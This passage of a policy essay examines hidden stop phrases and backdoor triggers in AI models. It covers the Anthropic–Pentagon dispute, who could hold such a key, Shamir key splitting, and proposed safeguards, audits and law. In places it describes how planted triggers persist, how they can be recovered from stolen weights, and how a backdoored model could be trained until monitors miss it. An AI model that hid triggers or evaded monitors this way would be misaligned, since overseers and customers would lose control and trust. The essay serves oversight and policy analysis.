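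On the majority's reading, good intentions would be no defence for a developer that planted a secret emergency stop, and a phrase that could make a military model refuse would be an obvious way to deny its use. Henderson's reading might well cover such a phrase too, because hiding it from the customer is deceptive, although the developer could argue that it meant to protect people and not to subvert anything. The two readings differ mainly over a supplier that tells the customer about its limits.

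### A military's veto problem and a supplier's limits

The Pentagon has a strong interest in tools whose use no supplier can veto. Commanders plan around the equipment they expect to have, and a company's limits may be unclear during an operation. For example, it isn't obvious how many people the military would have to watch before surveillance became "mass", or who would decide. Elected officials and courts are supposed to draw these lines, not a chief executive whom voters can't remove. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a version of this case for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer, who also filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses.

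The Pentagon could protect that interest without calling Anthropic a security threat. Nobody disputed that it could choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Lin noted that ordinary procurement powers would have let it remove Claude from its systems. The government argued that those powers wouldn't deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. That is a fair concern, but Michael's memo hadn't mentioned it, and ordinary rules appear to cover subcontractors too.

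Anthropic has an interest in being able to say what its product is unfit for. Its objection to autonomous weapons was partly a technical judgement, like a crane maker's load limit. Its objection to surveillance was more political, and a government has more reason to resent it. But the company stated both limits before the customer signed. Trade associations told Lin's court that the government's actions had led to cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships across the industry. In the D.C. case, TechNet (2026), which represents technology companies, joined three other associations in backing Anthropic.

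The Pentagon also has a practical reason to prefer open limits. If a supplier that declares a restriction risks the same label as a saboteur, it has less to lose by keeping the restriction secret. Most companies still wouldn't take that chance, since a customer that discovered a secret restriction would never trust them again. But a military that wants to avoid secret restrictions shouldn't penalize suppliers so heavily for declaring theirs.

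### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling on 13 October. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also objected that the Pentagon had designated the company without the advance notice Congress required. The majority had treated any such error as harmless, because Anthropic later received the government's materials and responded to them, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider.

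In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, even though Lin has set aside the other designation.

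## Who could hold the key

The judges who ruled against Anthropic in Washington worried about the control a supplier keeps over a model its customer depends on. A developer that still wanted an emergency key could try to reduce that worry by giving the key to someone else, or dividing it so that no one could use it alone. The table compares five such arrangements with a sixth, in which the developer has no hidden key and relies on a stop control that customers know about and that records every use. There is no public evidence that an AI company has tried any of the first five, so the entries are judgements.

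| Who holds the key | Speed | Theft | Coercion | Abuse | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One executive | Minutes | One person to rob or trick | One person to threaten | Nobody else has to agree | Almost none |
| A group inside the company | Minutes to an hour | Harder if several must agree | Their employer can order or replace them | Needs accomplices or a determined boss | Internal records that outsiders don't see |
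| An outside trustee | Hours | Depends on the trustee's security | Courts and governments can compel it | Little motive, but the developer can mislead it | A contract and the threat of a lawsuit |
| A government agency | Hours or days | A prize for foreign spies | Hard for a company, easy for a head of government | Most dangerous, because the state also has force | Courts and legislators, unless the key is classified |
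| Several bodies, each with a share | Hours | Needs several break-ins | Several bodies to threaten | Needs a conspiracy | Good if each body records its decisions |
| No hidden key, but a disclosed and logged control | Minutes | The operator can cancel stolen credentials | Leaves a record | Possible, but customers can see it and object | The best of the six |

### Holders inside and outside the company

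Speed is about the only advantage of trusting one executive with the key. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Forethought adds that many people might seize power only if they happened to find themselves able to. An executive with a stop phrase in a safe would always have that kind of opportunity.

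An executive is also easy to pressure. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract term. A minister who knew about a key could make a similar threat to get it, and if the key was secret, the public would never learn that the executive had given in.

A key held by a group of employees is harder to steal if several of them must agree before anyone can use it. But their shared employer can dismiss those who refuse. Internal procedures can also fail, as they did at xAI when somebody changed Grok's instructions without going through review. Keeping the group small protects the secret but concentrates power. Banerjee and Aarne see the same trade-off in the filters that remove poisoned training data. Dividing knowledge of the filters among teams makes them harder to evade, but leaves a few people with unusual power.

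An outside trustee, such as a law firm or a non-profit body, has little to gain from stopping a model, and a well-written contract can prevent the developer from dismissing the trustee during a crisis. But the trustee would learn of most emergencies from the developer, so a dishonest executive could invent one. The trustee also can't tell whether it holds the only phrase that stops the model, because the developer could secretly keep a second one.

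A government agency has legal authority that a trustee lacks, but it belongs to a state with police and an army, and a hidden stop could help someone who already controls part of those forces take over the rest. Public oversight of the agency might also be weak. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that Washington was reviewing frontier AI systems under an unpublished framework. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports critics' fear that officials were quietly deciding which companies got a head start. A government that keeps its rules for reviewing models confidential might do the same with its rules for stopping them.

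The agency holding the key might also be in a dispute with the developer. Emil Michael, who approved the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. If the task force held the keys, an official in a dispute with a company could help decide whether to stop that company's models. Foreign customers would also have reasons to object to Americans holding the key, as Chinese regulators did when they suspected Nvidia's chips of containing backdoors.

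A disclosed control avoids much of this. Customers know who can stop the model, and a log records who has done so. Somebody may still misuse the control, and a powerful executive may try to edit the log, so a copy of the log should go to a body that the executive doesn't run. The developer mainly gives up the chance of stopping a stolen copy of the model. That chance was about 5% in the earlier illustration, before allowing for a thief who retrains the model for other work.

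### Splitting a key among five custodians

The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) how to divide a secret so that any group of custodians of a chosen size can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing. Clipper's split was less flexible because it required both agencies' shares, so losing either one would have made the key unrecoverable.

Shamir's method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. Suppose that the secret is the number 42 and that any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The person dividing the secret picks two random numbers, here 11 and 5, and writes

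f(x) = 42 + 11x + 5x²,

keeping only the remainder after dividing by the prime number 97. The secret is f(0). The five custodians receive f(1) to f(5), which are 58, 84, 23, 69 and 28. If the first three meet, they calculate

3 × 58 − 3 × 84 + 23 = −55,

and adding 97 gives 42. Two custodians can't do this, because for each of the 97 possible secrets there is exactly one curve of this kind through their two points. A real system would turn the stop phrase into a very large number and use a larger prime.

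If each custodian independently has a probability p of some event, the probability that it happens to at least three of the five is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Suppose that each share has a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a year. A thief then gets enough shares to recover the key with a probability of about 0.12%. If the developer can reach each custodian 90% of the time, at least three are available about 99% of the time. Other thresholds give a different balance:

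| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets the key in a year | Chance that enough custodians are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

Three of five looks like a good compromise, and it beats a single custodian on both counts. But the figures depend on the custodians being independent. Suppose instead that all five work for one chief executive, who can order them to hand over their shares. If there is a 5% chance in a year that the executive turns dishonest or gives in to a threat, the risk becomes

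0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012 ≈ 5.1%,

more than forty times higher. Availability suffers too. If none of the five will act without the executive's approval, and staff can reach the executive 90% of the time, the key is usable about

0.9 × 0.991 ≈ 89%

of the time. The company would have gone to the trouble of appointing five custodians and be slightly worse off than with one. Clipper had a milder version of this problem, since both of its agencies belonged to the executive branch under the same president.

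Custodians should therefore have different employers, funders and, ideally, governments. They also need separate storage. If all five kept their shares with one cloud company that had a 1% yearly chance of a break-in, the risk would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

A thief can collect shares one at a time over several years. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, it has a 40% chance of being stolen within ten years, and the thief has about a 32% chance of getting at least three in that time. The custodians can prevent this by regularly adding a new random curve that equals zero at x = 0. This changes every share but not the secret, so shares stolen before the change can't be combined with later ones. If the custodians do this every year, the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2%.

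The 90% availability figure has to be the chance of reaching a custodian in the time the emergency allows. If each custodian has only a 60% chance of answering within half an hour at night, the chance of reaching three is 68%. One remedy is to let a duty officer order a short pause alone but require three custodians to extend it. Delay does much less harm when a key unlocks a dangerous ability or removes a model's refusals, so requiring more custodians makes sense for those keys.

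### What splitting can't protect

Dividing a phrase into shares doesn't stop people who have already seen the whole phrase from using it. The engineers who trained it into the model have seen it, and the training files contain it in plain text, perhaps hundreds of times. A program could choose the phrase, train it into the model and distribute the shares without showing the whole phrase to anybody, but then everyone would have to trust whoever wrote the program.

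The developer also has to test the phrase after each update, because further training can weaken it. That means putting the phrase back together each time. If the company updates the model monthly and each test carries a 1% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%,

which makes the custodians' 0.12% almost irrelevant.

Using the trigger phrase in an emergency exposes it to anyone who records the model's inputs, and the developer must then retrain the model and replace every copy. Someone who steals the weights can sometimes recover the phrase with a backdoor scanner, without the custodians' help.

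Signed stop orders suit divided custody much better. Three custodians can each compute part of a signature, and a program can combine the parts without assembling the signing key. The operator can also replace a compromised key with a software update. Ordinary training seems unable to teach a model to check signatures, so this form of shared custody, the strongest, is easiest to build into an open control outside the weights.

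### Safeguards that researchers propose

Most proposals aim to stop anyone from planting a secret loyalty or backdoor, and barely address who should hold a legitimate one. Forethought wants AI companies to train their models to refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and to have security that works even against senior executives. Under its proposal, separate teams would write the rules for a model's behaviour, turn them into training data and run the training, and several people would review all the code. Forethought acknowledges that two reviewers could still conspire.

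Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and storing that fingerprint in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the file, and it changes if the file does. Comparing fingerprints would reveal whether an intruder had swapped the model for another, but not whether a developer had planted a trigger during training. Banerjee and Aarne note that checks during training are much harder, since the weights change at every step. Saving a full record of each step would take an enormous amount of storage.

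In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee proposes that several independent teams sign off on each release, with a permanent record of each approval and regular outside audits. Banerjee would also limit researchers' freedom to test against the company's monitors, because someone with private access could train a backdoored model until the monitors no longer detected it. These measures would make it hard for one employee to plant a secret backdoor, but they would stop the company's leadership only if the independent teams were willing to refuse.

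Banerjee doesn't count a model as secretly loyal if a password merely makes it follow anyone's instructions without refusing. That is a sensible definition for research on loyalty, but a company that used it in its rules could promise never to build a secretly loyal model and still keep such a password, or a stop phrase. Rules meant to cover developer-held keys should name undisclosed triggers.

Forethought proposes sharing power over military AI more directly. Large groups of autonomous weapons would act only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger decisions would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. The armed forces would also buy from several suppliers. Banerjee and Aarne likewise suggest that governments use models from different developers to check each other's work, which would limit what the holder of any one key could do.

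All this takes time and money. Forethought notes that detailed logs also create a legal risk for the company, because a court could demand them as evidence. This gives executives a reason to resist logging, but it is also part of why logs are useful to everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market pressure will be enough. They want the US government to organise mock attacks on AI companies, publish voluntary security standards, set up a centre for sharing information about threats and fund research on detection. None of these measures would require a developer to say whether it had planted a trigger.

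### What the companies have promised

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. The company promises there to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from its intentions. A planted trigger would be an intended behaviour, so that promise doesn't strictly cover it. But Anthropic also says that transparency about the intentions themselves is important, and a secret trigger would be hard to reconcile with that. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline models, so it is unclear how much of it applies to a special version such as Claude Gov.

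Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists a takeover by Anthropic or its employees among the worst possible outcomes, and instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The commitment is valuable, but the company that trains Claude to follow it could also train it to make an exception. Critics writing for the legal website Lawfare argue that the constitution downplays who holds the power to shape the model's behaviour.

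OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the intended behaviour of the models behind the company's products. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". This statement of purpose doesn't commit the company to revealing hidden triggers. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes the objection that publishing a complete specification means little unless the company also promises to keep it complete. Otherwise it could start keeping the real specification secret the next year without breaking its word. The same objection covers models used only inside the company, which might follow different rules while doing its research or security work. These models could most easily pass a hidden key on to their successors.

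The White House accord of September 2026 adds outside checks. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company agreed to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. Each company must monitor its models' abilities and alignment, give an internal team the power to check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board.

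On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the board committees' first reviews by the same date. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

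The auditors' job is to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company that had planted a secret stop phrase could pass that test without mentioning it, unless the auditor asked. How much an auditor could find alone would depend on access, which the accord's clause on auditors doesn't specify. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. The accord would be much more useful here if auditors had both and each company had to give them a signed list of every trigger it had deliberately trained in.

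### Whether the law requires disclosure

No law found so far specifically requires a developer to disclose a planted trigger. The EU's AI Act comes closest. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Unlike a hidden key, this control is available to the people using the system.

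Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its limitations and the measures for human oversight. A supplier that left a working stop phrase out of the instructions would arguably break that rule. Developers of general-purpose models must also document their training methods and main design choices for regulators, and a deliberate trigger could well count as a main design choice. But regulators have to request the documents, customers don't automatically see them, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

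American law covers secret backdoors less fully. The AI Kill Switch Act would require open stop controls, but it is still a bill. The law behind the Pentagon's surviving designation of Anthropic lets the government exclude a risky supplier but doesn't require the supplier to disclose any backdoor triggers. Fraud law could apply to a company that falsely told customers its model had no hidden controls, but it would be harder to apply to a company that said nothing.

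An employee who secretly planted a trigger might face prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne say that US espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. In other cases they expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has applied it to someone who altered a model using access their employer had granted. If the company itself ordered the trigger, prosecutors would find it even harder to argue that the access was unauthorised.

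Customers can fill part of the gap through contracts. Forethought considers contracts one of the more practical ways to limit a developer's power, because neither side can change the terms alone. A hospital or an army could require its supplier to declare every deliberate trigger, say who can use each one, and accept heavy penalties for leaving any out. The customer couldn't confirm the declaration by testing the model, but it would have clear grounds to sue if an undeclared trigger were discovered.
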